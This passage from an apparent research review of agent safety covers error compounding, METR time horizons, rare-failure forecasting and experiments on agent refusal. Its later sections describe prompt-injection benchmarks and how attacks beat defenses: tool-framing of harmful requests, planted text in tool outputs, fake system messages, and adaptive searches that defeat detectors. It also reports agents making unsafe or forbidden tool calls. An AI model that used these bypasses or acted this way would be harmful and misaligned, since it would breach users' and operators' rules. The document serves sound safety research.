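*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuition for why expected loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. A learner that errs with probability ε at each step makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of about εT²/2 when εT is small.

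With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, a learner whose errors stay isolated makes an average of 0.1 bad steps in 100, while one that never recovers from its first error makes 4.9. Over 1,000 steps, the averages are 1 and 368. Both learners have the same chance of making at least one error, 63 percent over 1,000 steps. The quadratic growth is in the number of bad steps, so for safety it affects the amount of damage in a run more than the share of runs with any damage.

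A learner trained on an expert's demonstrations sees only situations that the expert reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that one mistake can lead to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, which the learner has not been trained to handle. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those answers. They tested it on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. If the expert could recover from any single bad action with little added loss, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than T².

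Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behavior cloning can often do as well. They accept that the 2010 bound is tight for a given ε, even in an environment with only three states. Their question was how much a learner loses after training on n complete expert runs. They analyzed training with *log loss*, which penalizes the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability and is also the usual loss for training language models. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, the loss is at most on the order of

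R × log|Π| / n

Here Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest total reward possible in a run. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows only linearly with T. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss, scaled to the total reward, did not grow with the length of the run. Simplified tests on text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

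The proof assumes that Π includes the expert's own policy. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth becomes unavoidable in the worst case, although linear growth is still possible under a condition similar to easy recovery. Language models are probably closer to this case, since people who write example answers don't all write the same one.

Both analyses also assume that the learner acts in the environment where the expert recorded the examples. A model that learned good behavior mostly from chats and then works with tools violates that assumption, so the more favorable result doesn't guarantee that its errors will grow slowly.

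### Task success as a half-life

METR's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to an agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant failure rate per human minute explained these results about as well as METR's own curve. If h is the 50 percent horizon, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

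S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a task of length h has a 25 percent chance of completing one twice as long. The model also predicts that the agent will succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as h, and 99 percent of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long as h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. Their ratio is 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from the predicted 0.32 to be within the margin of error.

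Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Humans did not follow this pattern. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the 12-hour ones. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would give a success rate of only 0.4 percent. Ord's text gives 6.25 percent, which understates the gap. Better error correction could explain the difference, but so could averaging over people of different ability.

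In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

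The choice of curve matters most where users want high reliability. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, the 99 percent horizon is about 10 minutes under the constant-rate model and 37 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord now calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones.

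Zhao disputes that the data show a falling failure rate. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier kind, and the combined curve flattens even if every task has a constant failure rate. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proved that many curves of METR's type could each come from constant, falling or rising failure rates within tasks, so a better fit can't show which is correct.

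Running the same task twice can help test whether the failure rate rises during a task. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, two independent runs of t minutes both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt). This equals the chance of completing one task twice as long at the same rate, and the two probabilities remain equal when averaged over tasks with different λ. If both runs succeed more often than a single run on a task twice as long, the rate probably rises within tasks.

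Zhao found this pattern for all five leading models in METR's older data when comparing runs launched at different times. In the newer data, it appeared for three of the five models that allowed the comparison. It disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human testers. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate in the main analyses.

This is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. Its interpretation also assumes that a long task is like a shorter one that simply continues, which METR's data can't test. A task's difficulty for an agent might instead grow faster than the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time. It hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30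 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

None of these curves gives p for safety failures, because an agent may fail a task without causing harm or take an unauthorized action while completing one.

### How long the runs are now

When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it estimated that the 50 percent time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The newest estimates are very rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were hard enough to show its upper limit.

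In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above that level are unreliable with the same tasks. The estimates also depend on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The 80 percent horizons are only a partial check because, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January post on the measure's limitations, they come from the same two-parameter curve.

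The human completion times used to calculate time horizons are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where the work required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from OpenAI and Google show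 much shorter time horizons on real work than METR's well-defined tasks suggest.

Even an exact horizon would not provide T for the compounding formula, because METR explains that a horizon measures difficulty, not running time. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) nevertheless describes the Mythos Preview result as the time for which the model "could work".

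If each tool-result step has a 0.01 percent chance of a safety failure, the median TraceLab session, with 15 such steps, has a 0.15 percent chance of one, and a run with 1,000 steps has a 9.5 percent chance. If longer tasks take more steps, developers have to halve the failure rate per step each time the number of steps doubles to keep the failure rate per run the same.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

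A developer can't test an agent as often as its users will run it, so the rarest failures may first appear after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures from an evaluation much smaller than deployment. Because they studied unwanted behavior, their work is more relevant to safety than the horizon data.

A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the behavior being tested. A test that records only whether the behavior occurred can't distinguish a query with a one-in-a-million chance from one with no chance. For a fixed output, such as a particular forbidden sentence, a tester can calculate even a tiny probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to successive tokens.

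The forecast then uses *extreme-value statistics*, which describe how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Engineers use them to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, 10 are above one in 100,000, and one is above one in 10,000. A tester who ran every query once would almost certainly not see the behavior. Each time the probability threshold rises tenfold, a tenth as many queries exceed it. If that pattern continues, about one query in a million has a probability above 10 percent, and a popular service will receive such a query.

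The extrapolation fails if the pattern changes beyond the tested range or if real queries differ from the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test set from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as new evidence arrives. Testers can also search for rare failures directly, by optimizing prompts or training the model to show the behavior, but these methods also depend on assumptions about what will carry over to real use.

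The earlier example of dangerous environments would be a hard case for this method. A sample of 100 environments has a 37 percent chance of including none of the dangerous ones. The safe environments all have a failure probability of zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The method needs risk to vary gradually. Such variation may be common, but a tester who finds only zeros can't tell whether it exists.

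Agents also make it harder to collect a representative sample. What an agent reads depends on what it does, so testers would need to sample whole working environments and let the agent act in them, not just draw on a log of past user requests.

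## Experiments comparing the same model in chat and as an agent

Researchers can test whether a model's good behavior in chat carries over to its work as an agent by giving it the same request in both settings. In most such experiments, the user openly asks for something harmful and the researchers compare how often the model refuses. Agents can also do harm when the request is innocent, but detecting that requires different tests. If the agent refuses less often, the cause could be the tools, the text they return, the wording of the prompt or a change in scoring, and few experiments vary only one of these.

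### Early comparisons

In 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues released BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that control a web browser. According to a later survey, GPT-4o complied with 12 percent of the requests in chat and 74 percent as a browser agent. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a higher figure from the same work, with the agent attempting 98 of the 100 tasks. People had rewritten the prompts for that test, so the result reflects the rewriting as well as the use of a browser.

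AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2025), pairs harmful requests with simulated tools that could carry them out, and records whether the agent refuses and how much of the task it completes. The paper found models "surprisingly compliant", but scores from agent runs alone can't show how the same models would have responded in chat.

Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) compared Llama 3.1 70B in chat and as an agent. The model refused all 28 harmful requests in chat and completed 18 of the tasks when it had tools. With so few tasks, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 81 percent. The requests also differed slightly, because the chat version asked for advice on the task and the agent version asked the model to do it.

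### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, health care, education and law, in matched sets of three. The first prompt is plain chat. The second comes with five tools for the field, such as one that starts a wire transfer. The third has the same tools and adds pressure of the kind people use to get around refusals. Half of the sets are harmful and half are harmless.

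Software checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or entering "skip_approval" where a form asks for an approval ticket. The main measure is *conditioned divergence*. If R is the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat, then

divergence = (requests in R that led to an unsafe tool call) / (all requests in R)

Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52 percent. The table gives the results for all five models. The second column is 100 percent minus the chat refusal rate.

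| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Divergence, ordinary wording | Divergence, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Every model made unsafe calls for some requests it had refused in chat, and the highest figure, 66 percent, comes from one model under pressure. But the figures don't show that tools made all five models less safe overall, because divergence counts only changes for the worse. For Mistral, Gemma and Command R, unsafe tool calls were less common than non-refusals in chat. These two rates don't measure quite the same thing, since a model can fail to refuse without giving real help, and an agent that makes no call can still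 write something harmful.

Command R's low divergence doesn't mean that it chose its actions carefully. It called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama.

The main confound is wording, since the chat prompts don't mention tools and the agent prompts ask the model to use particular ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to the tools alone. Running the agent prompts without any tools would have helped separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools.

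*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) kept the prompt the same and changed only the setup. It tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. The requests were ordinary business instructions, some with a complication such as arithmetic, an emergency or a claim of authority. Each model handled 250 requests in each of three setups: without tools, with a transfer tool that blocked forbidden payments, and with one that let them through.

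With tools, Llama broke the rules in 12 to 85 percent of runs and Mistral in 0 to 76 percent, depending on the type of request. Llama broke them in 63 percent of runs even when the request had no added complication.

However, a model without a transfer tool can't break a transfer limit, so in the text-only runs the researchers could check only whether the model's words violated the policy. The researchers state in their abstract that both models complied perfectly in these runs, but according to their results, Mistral did not. Its text violated the policy in 18 percent of runs with arithmetic, 18 percent of those with an emergency and 2 percent of those with a claim of authority. Mistral's violation rate for emergencies was also 18 percent with tools, so there was no gap for those requests.

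Yu, Carroll and Bentley also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 percent of the arithmetic runs but completed them in 41 percent. They conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk. That is true of any tool that blocks bad calls, but the size of this gap may come from how they counted. Half of the runs used the blocking tool, so if the model behaved identically in both setups, dividing completed violations by all runs would give 41 percent, exactly half the attempt rate.

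### Tools, instructions and wording

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave AgentHarm's harmful requests to eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They moved from chat to tool use in stages, changing the instructions and tools around each request but not the request itself. The table shows the average refusal rate and the rates for two of the models.

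| Setting | Average of eight models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| System prompt that encourages tool use, but no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to answer in prose | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| The same, with a system prompt that also says to call tools | 69% | 40% | 85% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to act | 53% | 10% | 78% |

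Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Models refused less often once they could see the tools, even when told to reply in prose, and less often still when told to act. In the cleaner version of the visible-tools test, which had no conflicting order to call tools, seeing the tools accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the total drop in refusals, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused equally often in chat, so a developer with only those results would have had no reason to prefer either. When told to act, Llama refused 10 percent of the time and Gemma 78 percent.

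A judge model classified the answers in the two settings without tools, while in the three settings with tools, software checked whether the model had called one of the harmful tools. This difference in scoring could bias the comparison in either direction, because a model might make one call and then stop, or avoid the tools and write a harmful answer. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that differences in scoring and wording may explain part of the gap. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so models that reason before acting might do better or worse.

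Rewording a request can have a large effect even when the model runs as an agent both times. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 pairs of prompts under agent-style conditions. Both prompts in a pair have the same harmful aim, but one states it directly and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. With the tool wording, refusals fell from 85.2 to 45.0 percent for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9 to 46.3 percent for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7 to 69.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reworded requests involving fraud or discrimination were especially likely to succeed. Models still often refused requests for hate speech, where the text itself is harmful, unlike fraud, which can be broken into steps that each look like office work.

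The developer's system prompt also affects how agents behave. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools for sensitive tasks in six regulated fields. They left the system prompt unchanged, added a reminder to check that each action was authorized, or added encouragement to call tools first and as often as possible. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied across these prompts by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 points for the most affected. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary tool prompts. Compared with a neutral prompt, a safety reminder cut divergence from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

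"Mind the GAP" compares what models wrote with what they did. Cartagena and Teixeira gave the models tools in every run, so the paper does not compare chat with tool use, although later papers, including "Behavior Beyond Text", describe it that way. Even with the safety reminder, there were 219 runs in which the model refused the request in its final message after it had already made a forbidden tool call. This shows that a written refusal is poor evidence that an agent did nothing wrong, but it doesn't show that the model would have behaved better without tools.

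### What retrieved text adds

Gupta and colleagues recorded the models' tool calls without carrying them out, so the models never saw a tool result. The gap they measured can't come from retrieved text. Other experiments let the model read something first.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters without retrieval, with access to Wikipedia and with web search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75 percent without retrieval, 68 percent with Wikipedia and 57 or 63 percent with web search, depending on the agent software. On another set, it refused 96 percent without retrieval, 85 percent with Wikipedia and 85 or 89 percent with web search. Retrieval lowered its refusals on both sets, but web search didn't always lower them more than Wikipedia did.

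To test the effect of the retrieved text, the researchers varied how much of it a small Llama model read. A single Wikipedia document noticeably reduced refusals, and up to four rounds of searching, with ten documents in each, reduced them only slightly more. Better searches, which raised the share of relevant documents found from 17 to 50 percent, didn't make the model less safe.

If harmful facts in the documents were the main cause, more documents and better searches should have made a bigger difference. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues suggest that retrieved material may lead the model to treat the request as a summarizing task, and that the agent's instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. Their main comparison can't separate these explanations, because adding retrieval also added a tool and new instructions.

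They also claim that retrieval agents often behave less safely than "uncensored" versions of the same models, which have been altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Their scores support this for some models on questions about stereotypes, but on harmful requests the agents nearly always scored safer than the uncensored versions.

Some of the failure happens before the agent reads anything. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page. The models fetched the page for 8 to 90 percent of these requests, depending on the model. When the user asked for a harmless summary of the same page, they fetched it 95 to 100 percent of the time. The models therefore often declined to fetch a page because the request was harmful, but not reliably. Training on written refusals made some of the models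 fetch pages for fewer harmful requests.

Averaged over the models, agents gave harmful answers in 74.5 percent of the cases where they had fetched the page. This figure doesn't measure the page's effect, because Nawal and colleagues deliberately chose pages that supported the harmful request and didn't run the same requests in an ordinary chat. That comparison matters because a model can give harmful answers without the page. Mistral 7B fetched it for only 8 percent of the requests but gave harmful answers to 67 percent of them, mostly from its own knowledge.

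The largest gaps come from *deep-research agents*, which plan an investigation, search the web over many steps and write a report. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models alone and inside such an agent. By the paper's main count, QwQ-32B answered 7 percent of harmful questions when asked directly and 49 percent as an agent. Moving from direct questions to the agent changed almost everything at once, including the instructions, the number of steps, the web text and the form of the answer.

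The count is also crude, since it treats any response without certain refusal phrases as a success. For Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 16 percent alone to 77 percent as an agent. A judge model that looked for refusals gave the same model a score of 0.01 alone and 0.10 as an agent. Both measures rose for every model, but the size of the increase differed widely between the two measures.

Chen and colleagues also tested parts of the agent setup separately. Asked directly, the model answered 9.9 percent of the harmful questions. Adding a role to the prompt, such as planner or writing assistant, raised this to between 13 and 22 percent. When the model instead received the tasks that each role would perform for that question, the figure was 51 to 76 percent. A task that covers one part of a harmful project may look harmless by itself. Most of the increase appeared when the wording of the request changed,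 as in the tool-framing experiment.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether tools keep a model from detecting the harm in a request, which could explain why an agent complies. They looked for patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A pattern learned from chat prompts also separated the two when tools were present, and one learned with tools present worked on chat prompts. In both directions, the pattern ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

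The models therefore still carried information about the harm, but with tools this information led to refusal less often. The researchers matched requests by how strongly the internal pattern marked them as harmful. Among the third with the weakest signal, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. The difference was smaller for requests with a strong signal, so models with tools in effect needed a stronger signal before they refused.

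Gupta and colleagues measured a related signal, the difference in a model's average activity between harmful and harmless chat prompts. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models and did not clearly change in Llama 3.1 70B. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker. When an unsafe run and a safe run are picked at random, the unsafe one has the weaker signal 76 to 86 percent of the time.

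They then restored the signal to its chat level during runs that had ended in unsafe calls. This prevented 90 percent of those calls in Gemma but only 13 to 34 percent in the other models, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Of the calls the models still made, at least 80 percent were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than which call it makes. It is also an imperfect measure of refusal, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often.

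In the deep-research agent, Chen and colleagues found that the writing stage registered the accumulated material as harmful but continued the report. Together, these results suggest that models can learn to recognize harm fairly generally while learning to refuse it mainly in conversation. They don't show which stage of training causes this. Rodríguez and colleagues note that it could be the original training on text, the later safety training or the training in tool use.

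### Frontier models from 2026

Most of these experiments used small or older models, but *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that can process images, including several of the leading ones released in 2026. Each request paired a picture with a harmful question, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with "How can I do this?" The agent version could zoom in on the picture, label objects, read text in it and run code on it. The table shows how often four of the models failed to refuse, averaged over three test sets.

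| Model | Without tools | With tools | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |

The increases are small but larger than the margin of error of about one point. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 68.7 percent, is relative and comes from one model, GLM-5V-Turbo, on one test set, where failures rose from 24.9 to 42.0 percent.

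Takehi and colleagues also separated the effect of tools from the effect of the prompt. They tested five commercial models with a brief prompt and with detailed instructions for working in steps, each with and without tools. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points under the brief prompt and 4.2 under the detailed one, while the detailed prompt added no more than 0.5 points. This agrees with the finding of Rodríguez and colleagues that agent-style instructions have little effect without tools. Neither experiment reworded the harmful request, a change that had large effects in the tool-framing and deep-research tests.

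To test whether a tool's output affects behavior, the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.0 percent with the real tool and 34.2 percent with the fake one, so calling a tool seemed to matter more than what it returned. But a zoomed picture contains only what the user supplied, so this result can't rule out an effect from web pages or files.

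Failures were more common in runs with more tool calls. Takehi and colleagues think that tool results may bury the original request, but a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to call tools, which could also explain the correlation. Stronger evidence for their explanation is that repeating the request and the picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6 percent on average. The gap was much larger for Google's own image agent, built on Gemini 3 Flash, which failed to refuse 48.2 percent of requests, compared with 33.1 percent for the ordinary model. However, the researchers couldn't control the agent's tools.

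The gaps for the leading models are far smaller than the average drop of 39 points that Rodríguez and colleagues found. Newer models may be safer, but the tools also differ. A zoom tool can help a model describe how to pick a pocket, whereas AgentHarm's tools could carry out the harmful request. Takehi and colleagues scored only the final answers. None of these experiments compares a 2026 frontier model's refusals in chat with its actions when it has the tools to do what the user asked.

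## Experiments with hostile text planted in tool outputs

In most of the chat comparisons above, the user asked for something harmful. In tests of indirect prompt injection, the user's request is innocent, but the agent will read text that someone else planted to redirect it. The agent should ignore that text and finish the user's task rather than refuse it.

### How AgentDojo builds a test

Many later experiments use or imitate AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which Choi and colleagues tried their false-data attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, build each test from four parts:

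1. A user task, such as "How many appointments do I have today?"
2. An attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code from the user's inbox to the attacker.
3. A planted text. The simulated environment has placeholders where an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email, and the attack fills them.
4. An automatic check. Ordinary code compares the environment before and after the run to establish whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it met the attacker's goal.

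Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The first version had four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gave 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 tests. The collection has since grown to more than 900 tests, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

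The *attack success rate* is the share of tests in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Against GPT-4o, a generic message saying that another task had to come first succeeded in 45.8 percent of tests. Using the correct names for the model and the user raised the rate to 47.7 percent, while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23 percent.

Success rates varied widely around the average. Attacks in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned, succeeded 92 percent of the time. One travel attack never succeeded, because it required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker models probably failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's, so a low attack success rate can reflect a lack of skill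 rather than resistance.

### What a success rate counts

An attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to work. If the attempts were independent, the compounding formula for failures over many steps would also give the chance of at least one success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports benchmark results from the security firm Gray Swan that can be compared with that formula.

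| Attempts | Measured success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The same model could be described as 95 percent safe or 37 percent safe, depending on the number of attempts. The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports such a spread from a test in which one basic attacker faced one basic defender 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker won more than 70 percent of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20 percent in nine, including three in which it never won.

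Attack success rates also depend on whether each attempt or each environment counts as one case. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4 percent of individual attempts worked against Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. That figure could come from a few environments where attacks often work, or from one or two successes in nearly every environment. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent would need to know which of these happened.

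Third, an attack's success rate can depend on whether the attacker could adapt to the system being tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product and reported that it succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of runs.

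Rehberger's page put an obstacle in the way of an ordinary request to summarize a page, without telling the agent to do anything harmful. The agent found its own way around the obstacle. It sensibly refused to run an unknown program it had downloaded, but then ran its own script in a folder where Rehberger had left a malicious file, which the script loaded. The 720 earlier runs, though good evidence about the attacks they included, provided almost no evidence about this one.

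### The public competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which participants could revise their attacks as they went. Gray Swan ran it in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each scenario had simulated tools and a rule that participants tried to make the agent break.

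Contest participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. The average success rate per session was 12.7 percent. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation they targeted, so the success rate by type of violation was 100 percent.

Participants could attack the agent by posing as the user in chat or by planting text in data that the agent would read. The table gives the average success rates.

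| Type of violation | Attack in chat | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap was widest for actions, where planted text worked almost nine times as often as chat attacks. This is consistent with models having learned to distrust suspicious users more than suspicious documents. But participants chose their own methods, and one category of violation had only chat attacks, so the table doesn't compare the same attack through two channels.

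Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single try produced a violation for 20 to 60 percent of the targeted behaviors, and in most models ten tries produced violations for nearly all of them. These rates are higher than a typical attacker would achieve, because each attack had already worked on some model. The attacks did transfer between models, and those that beat the most resistant models usually beat the less resistant ones too. More capable models weren't consistently more resistant. Common techniques included imitating a system message, pretending that a new session had begun, and imitating the model's own reasoning, which Ye and colleagues later did in their experiments.

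### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Most of the models attacked in the contest had only their built-in protections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that an attack chosen before a defense existed is a poor test of it, because a real attacker will study the defense first.

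Their automated attack on AgentDojo searches for effective text to plant. One language model proposes several versions of the text, and the researchers run the agent on each. A second model rates each version from 1 to 10 on how close it came to the attacker's goal, and the first model uses the ratings and the agent's outputs to write better versions. The search stops after 800 tries. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Fixed attack" is a standard message that comes with AgentDojo, and "tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished when nobody attacked it.

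| Defense | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Markers separating trusted from untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Detector (PromptGuard) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Detector (Model Armor) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Second run without the user's request, to expose planted commands (MELON) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
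| Detector (Protect AI) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Detector (PIGuard) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The defenses that reduced task completion little or not at all stopped almost no attacks. PIGuard did best against the adaptive attack, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it, because PIGuard also flagged harmless text. PIGuard made attacks harder to find, with the median successful search taking 46 tries, compared with 13 against the undefended model.

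Training a model to resist attacks interfered less with ordinary tasks but gave no better protection. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained against planted instructions, completed more ordinary tasks than the original model (73 percent compared with 57). The fixed attack worked on it 5 percent of the time and the adaptive attack 96 percent. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defense, resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases.

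Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent. In one challenge, which protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, at least one submission succeeded, but the share of successful submissions rounded to 0.0 percent.

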